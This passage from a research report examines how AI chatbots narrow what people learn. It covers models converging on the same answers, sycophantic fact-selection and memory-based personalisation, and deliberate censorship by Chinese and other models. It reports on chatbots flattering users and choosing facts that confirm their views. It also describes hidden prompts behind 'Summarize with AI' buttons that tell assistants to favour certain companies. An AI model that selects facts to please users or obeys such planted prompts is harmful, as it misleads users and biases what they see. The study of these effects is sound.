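These percentages make the models look narrower than they are, because the prompts asked for well-known people and many of the 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list are obscure. But no model ever mentioned Hans Zimmer or John Williams, who are both well known.

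The results were similar for mathematical proofs. Mathematicians have found at least 200 ways to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts, the models that Kirsten and colleagues highlight gave only Euclid's proof. Euclid showed that multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. This proof is correct and is enough for a student who needs only one, but a class of thirty who all ask the same chatbot will all learn the same technique.

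On another theorem, the Gemini models mostly used one method and the GPT models another. Asking a second company's chatbot may therefore add more than asking the first one again.

Kirsten and colleagues then tried three ways of asking for variety. They requested ten answers at once, asked nine times in the same conversation for a different person, or started a new conversation each time with a list of names to avoid. The table shows how many different valid names a model gave in ten answers to each of the 36 prompts, averaged over the ten models.

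| How the researchers asked | Different valid names per model |
|---|---|
| The same prompt ten times | 54 |
| One request for ten answers | 107 |
| Repeated requests for a different person | 136 |
| A growing list of names to avoid | 130 |

Ten ordinary answers to a single prompt contained an average of 2.9 different names, while ten answers in a conversation with repeated requests contained 8.2. All three methods made every model's answers more varied.

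Gemini 3 had the widest gap between the number of names it gave by default and the number it could give. Ten ordinary answers from it contained an average of 1.9 different names, the fewest of any model. When given a growing list of names to avoid, it produced 88 valid names in 100 rounds, the most of any model, so its narrow default was not due to a lack of knowledge. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, did run out of valid names, averaging 26 in 100 rounds. 71% of the names it produced were wrong for the profession, and it once listed Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

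The method of asking also affects how much a group of people would see. Within each model, repeating the request and giving a list of names to avoid worked about equally well. Across all ten models combined, however, repeating the request produced 511 different names, while giving a list produced only 275, because the lists led every model to the same next choices.

Another technique is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, limited to 100 answers, covered 93% of the valid answers to a set of simple questions when asked only for all of them, and 87% when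 also asked for probabilities.

All these prompts work only if the user already suspects there is more to find. Someone who wants to write about several physicists will think to ask for another, but someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe in pregnancy has little reason to request ten different answers.

### Arguments about public questions

Chatbots converge on arguments as well as facts. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by human writers with essays by five models from different companies. The essays answered questions from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers responded to the same question. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other from the same group in the same debate.

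By this test, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote that standards of hygiene vary between cultures, or that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

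Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was made. The researchers picked one representative argument per model, so the 3.4% shows how rarely the five models differ from one another and excludes variation between one model's attempts. Editors also presumably invite writers who will disagree, which makes the human figure higher than it would be for five people chosen at random. The human figure is still a fair baseline for a reader who would otherwise have opened the debate page. That reader would have found about five writers, most of them making a different point, whereas five chatbots would usually all give the same argument.

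To check whether the models were recalling old debates from their training data, Kim and colleagues repeated the test on six recent forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, published after at least three of the models had finished training. The gap was smaller but still large, with 84.0% of the human arguments unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

Asking each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible helped here too, raising the share of unique arguments to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which exceeds the human figure. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that the human writers had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. Many of the models' additional arguments had no human counterpart. Some of these may be good ideas, but the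 study didn't measure quality.

The models' supporting points were also more alike. Among essays that defended the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The human writers more often named a particular case, such as the failure to invest in flood protection before Hurricane Sandy. The models more often referred to abstract ideas such as "externalities" or to unnamed research, which a reader can't check.

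### Why the default answers bunch together

Researchers have proposed three main causes: how models choose words, the text they learn from, and the ratings developers use to tune them. Researchers have tested all three to some extent, and the evidence is clearest for how models choose words.

A model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and software then draws one at random, favouring the likely ones. Raising a setting called temperature gives the less likely ones a better chance. If the draw were the main cause of repetition, a higher temperature should largely eliminate it. Kirsten and colleagues tried three temperatures with Gemini 3 and got hardly any more names. Two of the model's stories about a chemist, written at different temperatures, were both about Antoine Lavoisier and differed only in their prose.

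In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found why raising the temperature fails as a way to get varied, valid answers. They mention that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. In such cases, a few valid continuations have most of the probability, and the other valid ones rank far lower, mixed with nonsense. A higher temperature makes both the nonsense and the lower-ranked valid continuations more likely.

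The researchers also built a filter that, for the first two steps of an answer, allowed only continuations that a separate model had classified as valid. The resulting texts differed more in meaning than those from any standard method, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.33 for the best of those methods. The model could produce other valid answers, but a rule based only on probabilities could not separate them from nonsense. The main problem therefore lies in the probabilities the model learned.

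Some of the bunching probably arises when a model first learns to predict text. If far more pages discuss Einstein than Lise Meitner, a model that copies those proportions will write mostly about Einstein, and it may exaggerate the imbalance. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with small models trained on an artificial language whose true variety the researchers knew. Most of the models produced less variety than the language contained, although the smallest training samples could lead to more. This shows that a model can lose variety without any human ratings, but an experiment with artificial sentences is limited evidence about what a commercial chatbot says about physics.

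Ratings can add to the effect if people prefer familiar text. To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses from a set of rated answers. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The analysis treated a response's rating as its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

rating = quality + α × ln p

Here p is the probability that a model without this tuning assigns to the response, so a higher p means more typical text. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two untuned models was used. Since α is above zero, raters judged typical text to be more helpful even when it was no more correct. This preference may be partly justified, because clear writing is probably also more typical, and correctness is only one part of quality.

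Even a modest preference of this kind can have a large effect after tuning. In the standard mathematical account, if several answers are equally good, the tuned model gives each one a probability proportional to p^γ, where p is the answer's probability under the original model and γ = 1 + α/β. Here α is the strength of the preference, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stick to the original. Suppose the original model writes about Einstein 60% of the time and Marie Curie 40%, and γ is 3. The new proportions are 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 0.216 to 0.064, so Einstein's share rises to 77%.

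Kim and colleagues found a similar preference in the automatic evaluators that now do much of the rating. All six they tested, including two trained on human preferences, tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones.

It is less clear how much of the lost variety is due to ratings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. Its Think version is trained to reason at length before answering, while its Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the model's variety before tuning, averaged over 15 kinds of task.

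| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Practising with automatic rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

In both versions, most of the loss of variety happened while the model was learning to imitate examples, before it was trained on comparisons of better and worse answers. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's steep drop to its examples, which came from only two other AI models, whereas Instruct learned from a broader set. Versions that skipped these first two stages and were trained only with rewards kept 93% of their variety on average, but they were much less accurate.

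Other work suggests the opposite. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and preference tuning destroyed it. The main cause of the lost variety probably differs between models, depending on what developers used at each training stage. Raters' preference for typical text is well documented, but it does not explain every case.

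Some of the variety that models lost in tuning consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of wrong answers separately from the loss of variety among right ones. On one set of programming problems, less than a tenth of the loss was among correct solutions, so tuning had mostly removed programs that did not work. On mathematics problems, about 60% of the loss was among correct solutions. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on a set of questions that includes contested topics, but the researchers had no list of right answers for that set, so they could not separate error from legitimate disagreement.

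Chatbots that repeat a small range of claims can also repeat false ones. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to tempt people and models into popular misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues asked each model the same question 16 times and took the most common answer, a method that improves accuracy on many mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, this method was less accurate for every model than using the model's single most likely answer. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer by asking again may therefore get the same misconception and take it as confirmation.

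## Do assistants give people the facts that suit their existing views?

Assistants tend to favour facts that suit a person's existing views, but in most experiments so far, talking to an ordinary assistant has not made those views more extreme. The worry here is that an assistant tells each person something different, which is a separate problem from narrowing what a whole population hears by repeating the same few claims to everyone. This can happen in three ways.

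Someone may ask a leading question, such as "Why is ibuprofen dangerous in pregnancy?", and get an answer to only that question. A sycophantic model may give a person who adds "I think it's fine" more reasons to think so. An assistant may also slant its answer because it has stored a note from earlier conversations that the user distrusts medicines. People can reread their own question and notice that it was leading, but they are less likely to notice what a sycophantic answer left out, and they may not know that the assistant has a note about them.

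### Leading questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way. The direction of people's terms tended to match their beliefs, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When another group searched for the health effects of a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they had deliberately worded the search to confirm what they already believed.

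Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of leading questions by randomly assigning 774 people to see ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Each answer acknowledged the other side, but the two groups still ended up with different beliefs. On nuclear energy, the gap was 0.50 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's rating lies from the average). The same two queries on Google had produced a gap of 1.39. ChatGPT's gap was about the same as Google's on petrol prices and larger on crime rates (0.53 against 0.29), so neither was consistently better. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

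Assigning people opposite queries exaggerates the everyday problem, because most people's own queries are fairly neutral. In another study, 751 people searched Google about caffeine, either in their own words or with the phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of initial belief predicted 0.64 extra points of final belief among those who used their own words, and 0.55 among those who used the balanced phrase. The direction of people's queries accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so they mostly kept their opinions for other reasons.

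A leading query can still affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Searching a second time did not weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs. But asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

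Broader answers changed people's views without any effort from the user. In the last study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give half of them the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other half a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the broader answers had a more favourable view of ageing afterwards, averaging 3.98 against 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. Their beliefs may not have been more accurate, though. Leung and Urminsky did not compare them with research on ageing, and asking for pros and cons will improve people's view of ageing whenever the plain answer is mostly about decline.

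Talking to a chatbot may also make people's questions more one-sided. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either an ordinary search tool or a chatbot. Both drew on the same 47 documents per topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. People who used the chatbot asked more biased questions. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this bias worse. These were early systems built for the experiments. Many current assistants rewrite a question into several searches, which could reduce the bias or add to it.

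### How often models agree with people

Chatbots have long agreed with users more often than they disagree. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five early chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Some of the opinions were correct, so some of this agreement was justified.

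Comparing models with people gives a better idea of how much agreement is excessive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict.

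### A chatbot that says only true things

An assistant can mislead people with facts if it picks the ones that please them. Companies therefore can't fully prevent sycophancy by having the model retrieve documents and limit its claims to what they contain. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

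In the model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately looks at two facts, such as a study that found no link to autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the true view and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
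3. The bot tells her one fact.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

An impartial bot picks one of two facts at random. A "factual sycophant" also tells the truth, but it picks the fact that better supports the view the user has just expressed.

The paper does not calculate how much this choice matters in a single round, but its settings make the calculation possible for a bot that is always sycophantic. Suppose the user has just voiced the false view. Both of the bot's facts favour the truth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, the bot can supply a fact that favours the false view, although only 40% of facts do. If the user has voiced the true view, the bot reports a fact against it only when both facts favour the false view, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

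Let q be her belief in the false view. The chance that the next fact supports that view is then:

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

| Her belief in the false view | Chance that the next fact supports it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 71% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% |

A user who thinks the bot is impartial multiplies her odds on the false view by 1.5 after each fact for it and divides them by 1.5 after each fact against it. On average, the next fact therefore raises her log odds on the false view once the chance in the right-hand column exceeds 50%, which happens when her belief in that view passes about 71%.

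With an impartial bot, the chance is always 40%. The sycophant does no harm on average to someone who is undecided, and it helps someone who already leans towards the truth. But an undecided user who by chance sees three more facts for the false view than against it early on would become 77% sure of it, and from there the bot tends to push her further. The same arithmetic implies that about 15% of users who start undecided would eventually become 99% sure of the false view, compared with less than 1% with an impartial bot.

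Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This happened in half the conversations when the bot was always sycophantic and could make facts up. Factual bots misled users less often. But even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, both kinds of bot misled users significantly more often than an impartial bot. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

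The researchers then simulated users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic and worked out how sycophantic it was as they went along. These users went wrong much less often. When the bot could make facts up, they did worse than with an impartial bot only if between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, because above 50% they noticed the sycophancy. A bot that gave only true facts misled them more often than an impartial one when at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic. It also misled them more than the bot that made facts up, probably because it is harder to detect that a bot is selecting facts than that it is inventing them.

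Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings help real people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. As the title indicates, the warning gave some protection. The result may not carry over to sycophancy, because a chatbot that argues with people may be easier to distrust than one that agrees with them.

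The simulations assume that the user has no source except the bot, never stops asking, and gets one fact at a time. In reality, people also hear from doctors, friends and the news, and one answer usually contains several facts. If the bot in the model had to report both of its facts, it could not choose which one to share. The 15% and 50% figures therefore don't indicate how many real people would be misled. The model does show that someone who relies on a selective source can be misled even if they reason carefully and everything the source tells them is true.

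### Experiments with numbers and politics

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people, using a classic puzzle in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example also suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by two". A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them more examples. Over three rounds, participants gave their best guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

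| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule, and become more confident without learning anything. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so flattery alone does not explain the result.

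The chatbot may have taken a stated guess as a request to check it, which would be reasonable in a guessing game. The puzzle was also abstract and low-stakes, and no group worked without a chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, some with a version told to question them, and some with a version that had no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

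The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the reverse. The third experiment tested facts and validation separately, and found that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes while validation made the conversations enjoyable. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. People may therefore fail to notice a one-sided selection of facts because it suits them.

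These effects came from chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. According to a later paper by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on people's attitudes.

### Why a sycophantic chatbot can still moderate people

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest test of ordinary sycophancy. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, dividing money between savings and shares, and working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

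The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that did not, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

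This is probably because the chatbot was informative as well as agreeable. Someone who leans towards keeping the $3 has probably already thought of reasons to keep it, so the 38% of considerations on the other side may be the only new ones. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

However, a version instructed to be more sycophantic favoured the participant's side by 59 points instead of 29, and it brought people together less. Its users ended up about as far apart as people who had not talked to a chatbot.

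These results are compatible with the number puzzle because the studies used different baselines. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave unselected examples, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no advice. Slanted advice can be worse than fair advice and still be better than no advice.

The tasks also limit what the result implies about politics or health. Few people have firm views on how to divide $3 with a stranger, and people may give up a passing inclination more easily than a belief they have held for years. Three minutes is too short to show what happens as people come to rely on an assistant.

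If people preferred the most flattering models, companies would have a reason to make assistants more sycophantic. The evidence on whether people do is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred validating chatbots to ones that challenged them, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models. They found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

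A chatbot can be sycophantic and still move people towards its own view. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group that only recorded their own opinions. The chatbot moved people in a pro-feminist direction, although it had no instructions to take a side. It was sycophantic in nearly all the conversations. Sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The shift suggests that an agreeable assistant may make a population's views more alike.

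### Memory and personal profiles

An assistant with stored memory can adapt its answers to a user's views even if the user has not mentioned them in the current conversation. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. The memories covered goals and beliefs as well as facts, and 28% contained information that EU law treats as sensitive.

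CJR also describes *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and Penn State that tested how such information affects answers. The researchers had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. They then gave several models the students' conversations, or short profiles based on them, and asked the models for advice.

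The advice concerned ten situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's readers had decided that the person did behave badly. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the person had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information about the user | Change with a memory profile, in percentage points |
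|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have mattered more than the personal information. When the first three models received the students' full conversations instead of the profiles, sycophancy rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama showed the opposite pattern, and its sycophancy rose by 25 points with the conversations. It also rose by 15 points after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of Llama's increase comes from having a long conversation in its input, whatever the subject.

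Jain and colleagues also tested political information by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Students then rated how well the answers matched their own politics. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no difference on average. But when a model could infer the student's politics correctly, its answers matched them better, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students and GPT's for 71%. Each answer explained only one policy, so students with different politics may have learned about different policies, or about the same ones in different terms.

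The study was small and used profiles the researchers created, so the memory features in commercial products may behave differently. CJR notes that no study has directly tested how personalisation affects the news and news sources people see.

There is even less evidence on whether a user's education or country matters. Gender and political views made no significant difference in Jain and colleagues' study, but everyone in it was at a US college. Country could matter through language. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, found that the chatbots evaluated the truth of political statements differently in languages with a lot of digital text than in languages with little. That would affect someone who asks in a less common language, regardless of what information the assistant has about them.

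Companies can also try to use an assistant's memory to promote themselves. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts told assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If such a prompt works, a single click could bias later answers towards a company the user never chose to trust.

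### When assistants correct people

Assistants also tell people that they are wrong, and people often accept the correction. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time.

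In a second trial, with 1,711 people, those who used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support their existing beliefs learned as much as those who used the ordinary version. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts make people more extreme, because the two studies measured different things. Someone can learn the correct immigration figures and still become more certain of an opinion about immigration. Participants in the UK trials were also asked to find things out, which may have led them to ask better questions than they would in a casual chat.

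The UK trials used a few models in short sessions, and Luettgau and colleagues note that newer chatbots can usually search the web. But other experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT, Google and no outside help in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and about as much as those who used Google.

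Good source material can make a chatbot better than the usual alternative. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide, and tested it around the November 2024 election. Compared with a traditional digital guide, it helped voters answer in-depth questions about the ballot measures and made them less overconfident. One would expect a chatbot that flatters people to make them more overconfident.

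A correction may not teach people to judge the next claim for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In one of its conversations, a participant thought that a genuine news item about an election in Kyrgyzstan was fake. The chatbot explained that soldiers often guard polling stations in politically unstable countries, and the participant became completely confident that the item was real. That was correct, but the same explanation would also have fitted a fake picture of soldiers at a polling station.

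## What do assistants withhold on purpose?

All the major AI assistants withhold some dangerous information, such as instructions for making explosives. Some also withhold lawful political information, often about the developer's own country. Both are filtering, in which a developer, operator or government deliberately makes a system refuse requests, omit information or exclude sources. A sycophantic assistant can also leave facts out, but without anyone having intended it to. Outsiders rarely see the decision behind a filter, so researchers usually have to infer it from the assistant's answers.

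### Where a filter can act

A company can filter information at every step that produces an answer. It can remove pages from the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can add a rule to the hidden system prompt or keep certain websites out of the assistant's searches. It can also run a separate program that checks questions or finished answers and blocks some of them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports such a block on the programming interface of the Chinese company DeepSeek, where a few questions produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

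An error message is obvious to users, but a gap in the training data looks like ordinary ignorance, and nothing in the answer shows that a website was excluded.

Where a restriction is applied also determines how far it reaches. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while restrictions trained into a model are copied along with it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found trained-in restrictions in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The downloadable version, which anyone can run privately, also refused questions about Chinese politics.

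### Open refusals and silent omissions

Silently omitting information is much closer to containment than openly refusing to provide it, because users who don't know something is missing have no reason to look elsewhere.

R1 openly refused when Naseh and colleagues asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army violently suppressed protests in 1989. It replied that it could not answer and was designed to be "helpful and harmless". When they asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 instead wrote that Taiwan had always been part of China and predicted reunification under the Communist Party, without saying how the movement arose.

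The researchers collected about 10,030 questions that R1 would not answer properly, after removing any that other companies' models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with stock official text and openly refused the other 2.7%. The collection contains only questions that triggered one of these responses, so the figures describe how R1 censors but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Many readers would recognise the official text as propaganda, but an omission from an otherwise ordinary answer is harder to spot.

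Qiu and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing R1's answers with the reasoning it writes first. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The service blocked 12 topics (1.9%) outright. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them.

Keywords are a crude test, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. None of the 20 neutral topics the researchers tried for comparison failed it, but even if the true failure rate were 11%, a sample that small would show no failures about one time in ten. Answers on the sensitive topics generally kept significantly fewer of the keywords from the reasoning than answers on the neutral topics did, which is better evidence.

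Models can also discourage people from a subject without withholding it. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models asked about restricted books mostly adjusted their warnings and hedges instead of refusing, and that the wording of the question strongly affected the size of these adjustments.

### Telling a refusal from missing knowledge

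A model may fail to answer because it lacks the information or because it withholds it on purpose. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of 14 models from the West, China and Russia. They asked each model to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported, and collected 156,486 answers.

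A separate model compared each answer with a Wikipedia summary. The researchers treated answers that described someone else as inventions and excluded them, because a company is unlikely to train a model to make things up. They counted only denials as refusals, and these made up 3.3% of the answers. Error messages and identical replies to many different questions suggested a separate filter, while refusals in varied wording suggested training. The researchers acknowledge that their method can count a model as refusing when it truthfully says it doesn't know the person.

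Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT and China's DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about public figures from their own countries. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about those from the United States and other developed countries, so the pattern is not limited to models from authoritarian states.

Noels and colleagues also counted silent omissions, which they defined as leaving out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out more about them. This result is tentative. On accusations of crimes and praise for opposing them, the models reached the 80% level for only nine of 57 Chinese-born figures. Models with high omission rates, including Anthropic's Claude, also wrote shorter answers, and the mostly Western panel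 of models may have made non-Western models look worse.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put each of 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models 100 times. Most of the questions were on subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor.

| Model | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% |
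| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% |
| Five US models | 0% to 2.8% |

Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese-language web. To test whether the Chinese models simply had less to learn from, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and US models. The gap between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. It should not have shrunk if the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general.

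Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Noels and colleagues would have excluded that answer as an invention. Some completely inaccurate answers are surely ordinary mistakes, since the US models gave them 6% to 10% of the time, but DeepSeek gave them about 22% of the time.

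### Changing only the country

Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. This largely rules out missing knowledge as the reason for refusals. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
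|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The US models also refused more often when the setting was China, though by a much smaller margin, so sensitivity to the country is not unique to Chinese developers.

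The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise other people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused organising requests more often even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among Chinese censors, who tolerate much criticism but suppress material that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled political criticism as not organising anyone 95.2% of the time.

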